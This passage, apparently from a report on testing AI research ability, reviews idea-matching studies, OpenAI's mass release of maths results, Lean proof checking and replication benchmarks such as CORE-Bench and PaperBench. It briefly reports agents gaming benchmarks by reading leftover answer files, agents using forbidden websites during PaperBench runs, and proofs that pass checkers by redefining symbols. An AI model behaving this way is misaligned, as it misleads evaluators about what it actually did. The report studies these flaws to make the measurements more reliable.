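If experiments are small enough, testers can run all of them and compare the results with a system's predictions. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models seven new language-processing papers with their code. Each model proposed five inexpensive experiments per paper, once as a single agent and once as a team of agents. For each experiment, the model set a numerical threshold in advance, such as an improvement of five percentage points, and stated the probability that the result would pass it. It also ranked the five experiments from most to least worth pursuing. *TasteVal* (2026) instead sets the task and measures how efficiently a model's experiments make progress on it.

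The agents proposed 415 experiments. Another AI agent then attempted each one, with up to 45 minutes on a single graphics processor, and all but three produced a result. AI judges checked how new the experiments were, and three AI auditors assessed their validity and value. Together, the judges and auditors rated 194 as valid, valuable and new. Only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. When Kanke asked models to list the obvious follow-ups to each paper, the lists included 44% of the proposed experiments.

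Agents were worse at choosing among their own proposals than at producing them. An agent's first choice was the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would be, but it was not measurably better than taking the experiment the agent had written down first. The agents' forecasts were more accurate than giving every experiment the same average probability. However, a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the five descriptions forecast about as well, so reading the code and searching the literature gave the agent no measurable advantage in forecasting.

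The pass rate is a poor measure of foresight because the agents chose their own thresholds. Four agents tested whether a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. Reviewers thought all four results supported the idea, but the three agents that had required a difference of 5 points passed and the one that had required 8 failed. Across all the sound experiments, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 25% of the time, compared with 52% for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. The OpenAI models usually set a harder condition, so their lower pass rate doesn't show that they predict worse. They also proposed two thirds of the experiments that were both non-obvious and beyond the original paper.

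Running an experiment settles whether a number passed a threshold, but AI models still decided which experiments were new and valuable, and two of the three auditors were also among the models under test. AI judgments of novelty are unstable, so the count of 194 is less trustworthy than the comparison of forecasts with outcomes. The experiments also had to fit into 45 minutes, whereas a laboratory's most important decisions are about projects too large to try out this way.

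### Comparing proposals with the next year's papers

A reviewer who rates ideas one at a time may also like each of ten proposals without noticing that they are all the same sort of idea. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, looked for this repetition by sorting ideas into types. They took 11,683 published papers, gave nine models the earlier work behind each one, and asked for a new idea. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas started from the thought that two bodies of work needed connecting, compared with 12% of the human ideas. Each such idea may be reasonable, but a laboratory that relied on them would neglect other kinds of research, such as explaining a known failure or building a new measuring instrument.

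Published papers can also serve as a standard for the content of ideas. *AI Idea Bench 2025* (2025) selected papers that appeared after a model's training data ended, gave the model the earlier work that had inspired them, and checked how closely its ideas resembled those in the selected papers. Comparing an idea with only one paper is a harsh test, since a good idea may resemble a different paper. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead compared large sets of proposals with everything a research community published next.

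The study covered four areas of AI research and limited the literature in each to work available by the end of 2025. Agents based on six models searched this literature and wrote proposals in sets of 300. The study compared these proposals with the papers published from January to August 2026, which numbered between 1,136 and 5,188 per area. A language model summarised every proposal and paper under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. For each 2026 paper, a search program retrieved the five most similar proposals, and an AI judge decided whether any of them matched the paper under each heading.

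Agreement on a heading counts for more if it is rare among people. Let *p* be the share of human papers that agree on that heading with at least one of the five most similar other human papers. The heading's weight is then

*w* = −log₂ *p*.

Each human paper's score is the total weight of the headings on which at least one proposal matches it, divided by the total weight of all five headings. The idea-matching score is the average of these scores.

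| Heading | Share of human papers with a human match (*p*) | Weight (*w*) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of contribution | 1 | 0 |
| Motivation | 1/2 | 1 |
| Problem | 1/4 | 2 |
| Research plan | 1/16 | 4 |
| Approach | 1/32 | 5 |

The weights add up to 12. Suppose one of the human papers is the bird study, and an AI proposal also aims to reduce errors in the rain, for the same reason, but suggests filtering out the rain noise instead of swapping backgrounds. The proposal matches the paper on motivation and problem, so the paper scores (1 + 2)/12, or 25%. If one human paper in ten gets a match like this and the other nine match on type alone, which scores zero, the average is 2.5%.

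Human papers don't match one another perfectly either. With the shares in the table, they score (1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/16 × 4 + 1/32 × 5)/12, or about 11.7%. The proposals' score of 2.5% is therefore 21% of the human level.

In the actual test, the human level was between 10.5% and 13.9%, depending on the area. The AI proposals averaged 18% of that level, and no set of proposals reached half of it. Overlap in the papers cited was a little higher, at 26% of the human level. The 18% figure measures only resemblance, not the quality of the ideas.

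The human papers had two advantages. They far outnumbered the proposals in a set, which gave each paper more chances of a match. But when Zhong and colleagues enlarged some sets up to 17-fold, to the size of the human reference, the scores levelled off well below the human level. The second advantage, which is harder to remove, is that people writing in August 2026 had seen the models and papers released that spring, while the agents had only the literature up to the previous December. Some of the agreement among human papers may therefore come from reacting to the same news. However, exposure to 2026 papers in training did not obviously help the models. The two trained before 2026 reached 26% of the human level, and the four newer ones reached 14%.

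Zhong and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is in turning a known problem into a concrete approach. In one of their examples, a human paper and an AI proposal both addressed how a trained model could adapt to a changing environment without losing old skills. The human paper added small trainable parts to the model, while the proposal left the model unchanged and had it look up stored observations. Cases like this are common, but the match rates support the conclusion less clearly. Human papers also match one another far less often on approaches than on problems. Llama 4 Scout matched human papers about a third as often as they matched one another in every category, so it had no special weakness in approaches. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was far behind on problems as well. When left to choose freely in machine learning systems, it matched the problems of 1% of human papers, while other human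 papers matched 28%.

Even agents with good taste would probably propose different approaches from the researchers' own. Li and Chen point out that the idea in a published paper is rarely the one the project began with, because researchers revise it as results come in. An agent writing a proposal has no results to learn from, so it may match the paper's problem but miss an approach that the researchers reached only after several failed attempts. Comparing proposals with the researchers' original plans would be fairer, but few researchers publish those.

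Evidence from political economy points the other way. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, report that the newest models design better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly fail to pick better questions. This may not conflict with the IdeaTaste result, since a well-designed study can still differ from the one a human researcher would have run. But the contrast makes it risky to generalise from IdeaTaste about which part of research taste AI lacks.

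### Whether a mismatch means a worse idea

A proposal that no 2026 paper resembles adds nothing to the idea-matching score, even if it is brilliant. The test could therefore favour systems that propose popular ideas. Zhong and colleagues tested this objection. Eleven experienced reviewers read 192 documents, half of them AI proposals and half 2026 papers, without knowing which were which. Half of the documents in each group had a counterpart in the other group. Each document received two reviews, and the scores were converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

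| | Overall rating | Feasibility | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI proposals with a human match | 39.2 | 66.1 | 54.2 |
| AI proposals without one | 37.9 | 61.5 | 46.6 |
| Human papers with an AI match | 50.0 | 74.5 | 69.0 |
| Human papers without one | 49.0 | 76.3 | 72.4 |

The unmatched AI proposals scored lowest on all three measures, so Zhong and colleagues conclude that they were weaker ideas, not good directions that people had overlooked.

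That conclusion is too strong for the data. The unmatched proposals scored only about one point lower than the matched ones in overall rating. The evidence against them is their expected success score, which was 26 points below that of the human papers, compared with 15 points for the matched proposals. Nearly a third of that difference arose because unmatched human papers scored higher than matched ones. Each group also had only 48 proposals.

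Judgments of expected success proved unreliable in the study by Si and colleagues, where reviewers gave AI ideas 6.00 for effectiveness before execution and 4.13 after it. That error favoured the AI ideas, so a similar one in IdeaTaste could mean the true gap is even wider. But the gap could also be narrower, because the reviewers in IdeaTaste were not really blind. They took 86% of the AI proposals and 39% of the human papers for AI work, and any who expected AI ideas to fail may have marked them down. Asking experienced researchers doesn't fully answer the criticism that the test rewards conformity, since they may share the preferences of the community whose papers set the standard.

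Comparing the models gives the objection more support. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas and received by far the lowest overall rating, 22.5. The three models that matched the fewest, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and K2 Horizon, received the three highest ratings. DeepSeek-V4-Flash even scored higher than the human papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, though not on feasibility or expected success. With 16 proposals per model, the exact order is uncertain, but these results don't suggest that raising a model's matching score would improve its ideas. A system might raise its score just by proposing obvious next steps that many groups are already taking.

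Experiments could settle whether unmatched ideas are worse, which reviewers' opinions can't do. Researchers could draw matched and unmatched proposals at random, have people or agents carry them out without knowing which is which, and compare the results, much as Si and colleagues did. This would test the matching score's predictive validity, or how well it predicts later outcomes. If the unmatched proposals succeeded as often as the matched ones, a low score would show only that AI systems and people look for ideas in different places.

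## Unsolved problems as tests

Reviewers can check a system's solution to an unsolved problem once the work is finished, whereas reviewers of a proposal have to predict how the work will turn out. Nobody needs to know the answer in advance, and a correct solution is new by definition. Unsolved problems are therefore the most direct test of the discovery claim, but only if they meet several conditions.

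### What makes a problem a fair test

An open problem rules out one kind of contamination, because no solution exists for a model to have seen. The model may have read the question many times, along with partial results and failed attempts, but so have the researchers who work on it. The protection against contamination is especially strong when experts expected a different answer. In October 2026, OpenAI released an algorithm for multiplying two *n*-bit numbers in which the number of steps grows more slowly than *n* log *n*. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, Harvey (2026) found the result plausible but had not checked most of the details, and noted that experts had widely believed *n* log *n* to be optimal. A model that only repeated the literature would have answered that no such algorithm exists.

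An unsolved problem protects against copied answers only until someone publishes a solution. In late October, OpenAI announced a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Anthropic released its own proof within days, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch. Outsiders can credit Anthropic's model with a discovery only if they know that it had not seen OpenAI's proof.

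A problem listed as open may also have been solved already. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a database of problems posed by Paul Erdős. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice-president announced that GPT-5 had solved some of them, then deleted the post after the backlash described in eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. GPT-5 had found solutions that mathematicians had already published, but the database listed the problems as open because Bloom had not known of those papers. In a case from early 2026, reported in Slashdot's *AI Models Are Starting To Crack High-Level Math Problems*, the overlap was only partial. ChatGPT's proof resembled earlier work by the mathematician Noam Elkies but differed in important ways and solved a version of the problem more completely.

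People should also have cared about the problem before anyone solved it. Unanswered questions are easy to find, and reasons why an answer matters are easy to think of afterwards. Earlier papers that tried to solve the problem, or whose conclusions depend on it, are better evidence of its importance because they were written before anyone knew who would solve it. Age alone is weak evidence, since a problem can stay open for fifty years because it is hard or because nobody tried to solve it.

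The remaining conditions are that people can check a solution and that testers count every attempt, including failures. OpenAI's largest release of mathematical results shows how important both conditions are.

### The release of 6 October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 open problems, all produced by a model it had not released. Humans contributed little in most cases. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing per result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive public service. At least one of the most striking results, about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, came from a different procedure and probably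 took much more computing.

OpenAI also said that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The success rate is therefore 372/4,000, or about 9%. It is lower if only full solutions count. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

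| What counts as a success | Problems | Share of 4,000 tried |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution | About 234 | 5.9% |
| Full solution or special case | About 335 | 8.4% |
| Any progress | 372 | 9.3% |

The model made no reported progress on more than nine in ten of the problems it attempted. Without the number of attempts, a reader would have seen 372 successes and no failures, and could easily have concluded that the model solves most of the problems it receives. The successes are still extraordinary, because mathematicians had not solved these problems. But a mathematician who brings the model one similar problem should expect about a 9% chance of progress and a 6% chance of a full solution.

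OpenAI's earlier announcements had encouraged the more flattering impression. In September, before releasing the results, OpenAI reported in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. In August, its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten solutions found with about $2,000 worth of tokens, or about $200 each. According to an unconfirmed rumour repeated by theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of a mathematics forum, the company had tried about 500 problems to get those ten. If the rumour is true and failures cost as much as successes, each solution cost about $10,000, counting failures.

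The same correction applies to the October results. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result took between $100 and $1,000 of computing. If each failure took as much, the cost per problem with progress rises by a factor of 4,000/372, to between about $1,100 and $10,800.

A success rate also depends on how testers choose the problems. Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%. The model need not have got worse, because the later list may simply have contained harder problems. The number of attempts at each problem matters too. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is

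1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt (*p*), it has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in fifty attempts. Reporting only that it solved the problem would make a model that nearly always fails look reliable. Making that many attempts can still be worthwhile if the answers are easy to check, but the report should give the number of attempts (*k*).

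Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the test, because the model is not public. The company is the only source for the count of 4,000, and it released the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results. A week before the release, AGMAI, an independent group of mathematicians, had recommended in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) that laboratories stop testing advanced problems on closed models. To make such tests more useful as measurements, a laboratory should at least publish the list of problems it tried, so that others can judge how hard they were and later try the unsolved ones on another model.

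### What a proof checker settles

OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on the same day, and specialists might take months to check one long proof. Less than 24 hours later, OpenAI withdrew three of them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two relied. By 10 October, 14 more had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for advanced mathematics. These figures are a minimum, since they include only errors found in the first few days.

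A proof checker can do much of this work. To use Lean, the most common one in these releases, someone writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic. About 45% of the 722 papers came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. The three withdrawn papers had none. This is only weak evidence that Lean catches such mistakes, because the same error led to all three withdrawals and more than half of the 722 papers had no Lean code anyway.

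The kernel is software and can have bugs. AI systems found several in 2026, and *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes how Lean's developers responded. Users can now check the same proof with several independently written kernels, which are assumed unlikely to share a bug. One kernel, con-leche, comes with a proof that its checking method is consistent. Its creator had not seen an AI agent exploit a kernel bug without being asked to (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). A mistake in the reasoning is no longer a serious worry for a proof that passes several kernels.

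A bigger worry is that the formal theorem may not be the one people wanted. *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, by the pseudonymous Sonny, gives seven small examples, including files that appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5 or that 1 is prime. Three of them pass every automated check because they change the meaning of a familiar word or symbol, which only a person who reads the definitions can catch.

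In real research, a mismatch can be less obvious. For example, 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. A theorem about how many steps this takes needs a definition of a step. If one step could multiply numbers of any length, a program could pack the whole list into one enormous number and compare all pairs with one multiplication. The theorem would then be correct but would not apply to real computers. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) avoids this by limiting the length of the numbers a computer can handle in one step.

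Some definitions are easier to inspect than others. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement of the zeta function result is nine lines long and uses the standard definition from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which leaves little room for tricks. But when they wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in the release matched the original problems. A month later, according to Xena, still no one had systematically done the necessary tests. A formal proof may also cover less than the paper. For example, OpenAI's Lean proof about the exponential time hypothesis gives a slightly weaker bound than its manuscript, although the bound is strong enough to refute the hypothesis.

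Lean cannot establish whether a result is significant. It accepts a proof of 2 + 2 = 4 as readily as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which an AI-written Lean proof established in November 2026. Evidence of significance has to come from elsewhere, ideally from a record that predates the solution. Leech and colleagues report that the October release covers 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, but AI models compiled that ranking, and AI judgments of research ideas are unstable. In Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), 32 mathematicians recommended that formal proof supplement existing practice and that subject experts guide the building of formal libraries. Experts can also judge whether a definition captures what the field means by a term.

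### Dividing the credit for 3SUM

The importance of 3SUM was documented long before anyone found a faster way to solve it. The textbook method takes a number of steps proportional to *n*² for a list of *n* numbers, and decades of work had reduced that only by small factors. A similar problem, finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, takes about *n*³ steps. Computer scientists came to assume that no method could lower either exponent. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a previously unpublished note from about two years earlier that calls both conjectures widely believed. For each of the two problems, the note counts 15 to 20 others that could be solved faster if and only if that problem could.

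Alman and Vassilevska Williams lowered the exponents from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995. Even with no extra overhead, an exponent of 1.9992 saves only about 1% of the steps for a list of a million numbers. The result is useful to theorists because it refutes two assumptions on which researchers had built many arguments.

The paper gives an unusually detailed account of who did what.

| Part of the work | Who did it |
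|---|---|
| Choosing a problem in the theory of cryptography | An Anthropic employee |
| Earlier reductions linking 3SUM and shortest paths to a problem about triangles | Many researchers |
| The new algorithm | Claude, in one session with no human input |
| A clearer presentation, deterministic versions, a data structure and further consequences | Alman and Vassilevska Williams, with help from Claude |
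| A Lean proof of the main results | An internal Anthropic model |

In the triangle problem, a program has to decide for every link in a network whether it forms part of a triangle. Claude found a faster algorithm for a lopsided version of this problem by changing a 1982 method of multiplying matrices so that it does only the work needed for the relevant matrix entries. Researchers had already built reductions from other problems to the triangle problem, mostly to argue that it was hard. A reduction turns one problem into another, so that a fast algorithm for the second also solves the first quickly. Through these reductions, Claude's algorithm also speeds up 3SUM, shortest paths and many other problems.

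The employee had asked Claude to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that rely on the hardness of a related problem, and Claude undermined the assumption behind them. Because Claude had not been looking for this result, the case is better evidence of open-ended discovery than a solved problem from a list, but worse evidence of a success rate. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many sessions Anthropic ran on open problems and how many produced no result.

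The session supports crediting Claude with the discovery, since the algorithm was new and Claude found it without human input. The published paper is a joint product. Alman and Vassilevska Williams replaced one of Claude's reductions with known ones, proved additional results, and take responsibility for the whole text. They also made the algorithm easier to use, which is part of a research contribution. Other releases show why this work is valuable. Mathematicians complained about the writing in OpenAI's October papers, and Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) expresses the hope that people, perhaps with AI, will simplify and strengthen the important ones. Within days of the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, two computer scientists had posted simpler proofs.

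Alman and Vassilevska Williams had also come close to the 3SUM result, but the similar approaches they tried with other algebraic identities failed. After the paper appeared, Vassilevska Williams tested how much that earlier work could help AI models. She gave two public models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, a student's notes on the failed approach, the 1982 paper and a request to refute some related conjectures. Both refuted them in under half an hour, and after one more prompt each produced a fast algorithm for the lopsided triangle problem. Without the notes, neither model could refute the conjectures in three tries.

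The comparison is small because it includes only one run per model with the notes. The prompts also reflected hindsight, since they pointed to the right 1982 paper and implied that a refutation existed. The experiment is still useful for dividing credit, because testers can add or remove one human contribution, rerun the model and measure the difference. Here the notes made a large difference to the two public models, while Anthropic's internal model found the algorithm without them, though it did rely on the published literature.

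Testers who want to measure the model's contribution should therefore keep its original output and have specialists grade it before anyone improves it. Papers could also state which work the model did and which people did. Hexagon, an online repository for mathematics, labels Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) as primarily AI-generated text of which people understand some parts. The label is coarse, but unlike a list of authors, it distinguishes who wrote the text from how much of it people understand.

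### Fixing the problems in advance

If testers publish the list of problems before anyone runs a model, a developer can't quietly drop the failures. Collections of open problems can serve as such lists, though each favours certain kinds of problem.

FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of research problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. Epoch AI has answers to the ordinary FrontierMath problems but not to these, so a program checks whether a proposed solution has the required properties. For example, a problem might ask for a network with certain features, which could take years to find but takes seconds to check. This makes scoring quick and impartial, and avoids having to translate a proof into Lean. But it suits problems that ask for an object or a procedure better than those that ask why something is true in general.

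Bloom's Erdős database is larger and more varied. By 24 July 2026 it listed 1,217 problems, 555 of them solved, according to MICDE's *The Scientific Challenge Atlas*, a page by a computational science institute at the University of Michigan. One large effort to produce formal proofs solved 9 of 353 open problems, or 2.5%, at a few hundred dollars per problem. If the effort spent that much on every problem it tried, each solution cost about 39 times as much, or more than $10,000 at $300 per problem. The number of attempts also matters for a famous result from the list. In May 2026, OpenAI announced a breakthrough on how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. It found the proof while evaluating a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems, so the relevant number of attempts is the size of that collection.

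The Erdős problems vary enormously in difficulty, and some received little attention before AI developers became interested in them. The easier ones tend to be solved first. If one model solves 10% of the open problems and a better model then solves 5% of those left, the lower rate may only mean that the remaining problems are harder. A fair comparison would give both models the same problems before either set of solutions became public.

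The Scientific Challenge Atlas extends the idea beyond mathematics. Its editors require each entry to state a question, the form an answer would take and a way to verify it. They accept problems that might be solved by reasoning from existing data and theory, or by searching with a trusted model, such as a simulation that predicts how a design will behave. MICDE lists OpenAI among the collaborating institutions. The problems may still be suitable, but a company whose models may attempt them has an interest in which ones are accepted, so independent editors should have the final choice.

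A fixed list of problems does not force anyone to report failures. People who solve a problem in the Atlas can email the solution, code and data to the editors, but the editors may not hear from people who tried and gave up. Medical researchers face a similar problem and register trials before they begin. AI developers could likewise register the model, problems, number of attempts and computing budget, then publish every outcome.

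Even with complete records, the test doesn't measure the ability to choose problems. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher quoted in The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026), said in June that the models "don't have broader agendas". The 3SUM session suggests that they can at least leave an assigned task for a more important one, but they get no credit for this when tested on a list of set problems.

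### Fields that need new measurements

The Atlas excludes problems that only new measurements can settle, which make up much of biology, medicine and ecology. Suppose a system studying the bird recordings proposes that birds sing at a higher pitch when it rains. If all the existing recordings come from dry days, reasoning can't show whether this is true. Someone has to record birds in the rain, possibly for a whole season.

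The speed of checking then limits how many answers a test can include. Con-leche can check the whole of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, according to de Moura, so testers can easily have a model try thousands of problems and keep the proofs that pass. A model could propose thousands of drug treatments just as quickly, but testing each would take patients, money and perhaps years. Testers would have to select a few proposals, and the result would partly measure their skill at selecting.

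Experiments also give less certain results than proofs. Suppose a system proposes 4,000 hypotheses, of which 1%, or 40, are true. Experiments that detect 80% of true effects will confirm 32 of these. If they also wrongly confirm 5% of the 3,960 false hypotheses, they will add 198 false discoveries. Only 14% of the 230 apparent successes will then be real. Counting attempts is therefore even more important here than in mathematics. Readers who see only the 230 successes will badly misjudge the system, and testers need a second round of experiments before they can score it.

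One partial solution is to test systems on measurements that scientists have already planned. Before a telescope survey or a clinical trial reports its results, testers could ask a system for specific predictions and later compare them with the data. This method adds little cost and keeps the answer out of the training data. It tests how well the system predicts the result of an experiment that people designed, but not whether the system would have thought of a better experiment.

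## Replicating published results and rediscovering hidden ones

In fields where new measurements take years, testers can use results that people already have. In a *replication* test, an AI system tries to reproduce a published result. In a *rediscovery* test, it looks for a result that the testers know but it has not seen. Both are fairly quick to score because somebody has already done the research, but for the same reason, even a perfect score adds nothing to the field. These tests therefore measure only the skills that a research contribution requires.

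Benchmarks leave more of the research to the system when they give it less to start from. CORE-Bench provides a paper's code and data, PaperBench provides the paper without the code, and InnovationEval provides only a goal and a baseline to beat.

| Test | What the system receives | What it has to do | Research stage added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench, hardest level | Code, data and a short guide to them | Get the code running and report certain results | Carrying out, with someone else's code |
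| PaperBench | The paper and a few clarifications | Write the code and run the experiments | The rest of carrying out, plus any details of design that the paper omits |
| InnovationEval | A goal, a baseline and computing time | Invent a method that beats the baseline | Forming an idea, designing experiments and interpreting results |

None of the three covers choosing a problem or convincing others. The meaning of "replication" also varies. In *ReplicatorBench* (2026), a benchmark for the social and behavioural sciences, it means repeating a study with new data. Researchers who use the word this way call repeating a study with the original data "reproduction", which is all that CORE-Bench tests.

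### Running the authors' code

*CORE-Bench* (2024) has 270 tasks from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine, with three levels of difficulty. At the hardest level, the agent has to install the right software, run the paper's code and answer questions about the output. In one task, it reruns the analysis from a heart study and reports which group of participants has the highest median on a particular measurement.

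When the benchmark was new, the best agents solved about 20% of these tasks. By December 2025, according to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 42% with the benchmark's standard harness and 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness. The benchmark's developers then found that they had marked eight tasks too strictly and that a ninth had become impossible because the paper's data was no longer online. These corrections raised the Claude Code score to 95%.

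Agents could still get a score like that through shortcuts. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) searched the agents' logs and found that an agent could solve 20 of the 45 tasks without doing the work, for instance by reading the answer in a file left over from the original authors' run. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes similar leaks at the easier levels. Agents could also guess some answers at those levels because papers often report a p-value as below 0.05.

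But shortcuts don't explain the high scores. Nadgir and colleagues corrected or removed the faulty tasks and added ten new ones. On the resulting 39 tasks, the best agent scored 100% and several others 97.4%. Agents also solved between 84% and 100% of 19 tasks drawn mostly from engineering, physics and economics, so the skill is not confined to the original fields. Performance depends heavily on the harness, however. GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the corrected tasks with OpenAI's own harness but 51% with CORE-Bench's standard one. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 100% with the standard harness.

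The papers are easier to replicate than most. They come from Code Ocean, a site where authors publish code that others can run. The developers kept only papers whose results they had reproduced and whose code ran in under 45 minutes. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticises this as a clear bias towards projects that were already reproducible. For comparison, AI Snake Oil's *Can AI automate computational reproducibility?* cites a 2022 challenge in which experts who had the code and data failed to reproduce over a third of machine learning papers.

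To test agents on less carefully selected papers, Nadgir and colleagues chose 20 without requiring that anyone had confirmed them to be reproducible. Five members of the team made 50 attempts to replicate a result, 25 with GPT-5.4 and 25 without AI. The attempts without AI took 2.1 times as long, and the true difference is probably larger because five of them hit the three-hour limit. In 19 of the 25 attempts with AI, the agent needed no help once a person had started it. Nobody checked the results against an independent answer, so the experiment measured how quickly people got a result but not how often it was right.

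Agents can't fill that gap by judging their own work. In repeated runs of the corrected benchmark, five OpenAI agents solved 93% of the tasks but on average rated their answers only 32% likely to be correct. Their confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, so a researcher without an answer key would have to check every answer.

### Working from the paper alone

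In *PaperBench*, an OpenAI benchmark (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), the agent receives one of 20 machine learning papers from 2024, with some clarifications from its authors, and has to write all the code from scratch. It may search the web but may not open the authors' code. When it finishes, the testers rerun its code on a clean machine, so numbers copied from the paper into a results file don't count as experimental results.

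One of the authors of each paper helped to write its rubric, which has the shape of a tree. The root is the whole replication, the branches are the paper's main contributions, and the leaves are single conditions that an AI judge marks as met or not met. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves between them. Some leaves require code that looks correct, some require that it ran, and some require a result that matches the paper. Every item has a weight relative to the others on its branch, and the score of a branch is the weighted average of the items directly below it:

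*S* = (*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + …) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …).

Suppose two agents try to replicate the bird paper. The rubric has two branches, the swapped backgrounds with weight 3 and the random-noise control with weight 2.

| Branch | Condition | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped backgrounds | The code swaps backgrounds between sites | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| | The training runs to the end | 1 | 1 | 0 |
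| | Errors in the rain fall to about 25% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Random noise | The code adds the right amount of noise | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | The training runs to the end | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| | Errors in the rain fall to about 30% | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Agent A scores (1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.5 on the first branch and 1/4 = 0.25 on the second, so its total is (3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25)/5 = 0.4. Agent B scores 0 on the first branch and 1 on the second, so its total is also (3 × 0 + 2 × 1)/5 = 0.4. Their totals are equal even though Agent B fully replicated one of the two results and Agent A replicated neither. A PaperBench score therefore measures how much of the weighted work an agent did, not how many results it replicated.

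In the original tests, from April 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 21.0%, and OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%. Most models stopped early, saying that they had finished or could not go on. When Starace and colleagues used a harness that didn't let agents stop early and told them to work in small steps, o1 rose to 24.4% and Claude fell to 16.1%. On three of the papers, machine learning researchers who had doctorates or were studying for them reached 41.4% after 48 hours of work, counting the best of three attempts at each paper. On the same papers, o1 scored 26.6%. It led at first but made little progress after the first hour.

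These models are now several generations old. A high score from a current model would also be harder to interpret, because the authors' code for almost all of the papers is online and newer models may have learned it in training. Even in 2025, Starace and colleagues caught agents using forbidden websites in 10 of 646 runs and scored those runs zero.

PaperBenchX, a benchmark from UniPat AI, gives a better idea of what current models can do. It covers 12 scientific fields. In each task, an agent uses the field's professional software, such as an electromagnetic simulator for antennas, to repeat a specified experiment from a paper. Specialists first carried out every task to make sure it was feasible. *复现论文，10 个模型集体“翻车”！PaperBenchX 找到了 AI 科研的卡点* (黄, 2026) reports the results of ten agents on 93 tasks. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 59.1%, and Claude Fable 5.1 came second with 58.2%.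 But a task counts as fully replicated only if the agent scores more than 90% on it, and Astra did so on only 13 tasks (14%). On 70 of the 93 tasks, no agent achieved full replication.

An agent can have a good average score but complete few replications. If an experiment has ten requirements and an agent has an independent 90% chance of meeting each, it will meet all ten only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). On average, the agents in PaperBenchX earned more than 60% of the points for building the model of the system under study and for running the calculations, but only about 43% for scientific validation, which covers whether the results support the paper's conclusion.

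In one of Astra's failures, for example, the task was to simulate eight small antennas inside a phone. Astra copied an important dimension from the paper into its parameter file, but the simulated structure did not use it. Both simulations ran without errors, and some of the results matched the paper. More computing would not have helped, because the software was simulating the wrong antenna.

Developers have begun to use replication for training as well as testing. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), Inherent Laboratories describes 310 tasks made from 100 papers. Each task removes a figure from a paper, and an agent called Faraday has to recreate it by running the experiments. An AI judge that can see the original figure grades the attempt. This training may make agents more useful, but it will also make replication scores weaker evidence about other research skills,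 because an agent could become very good at working towards a known target and still do poorly without one.

### Two similar tests with different results

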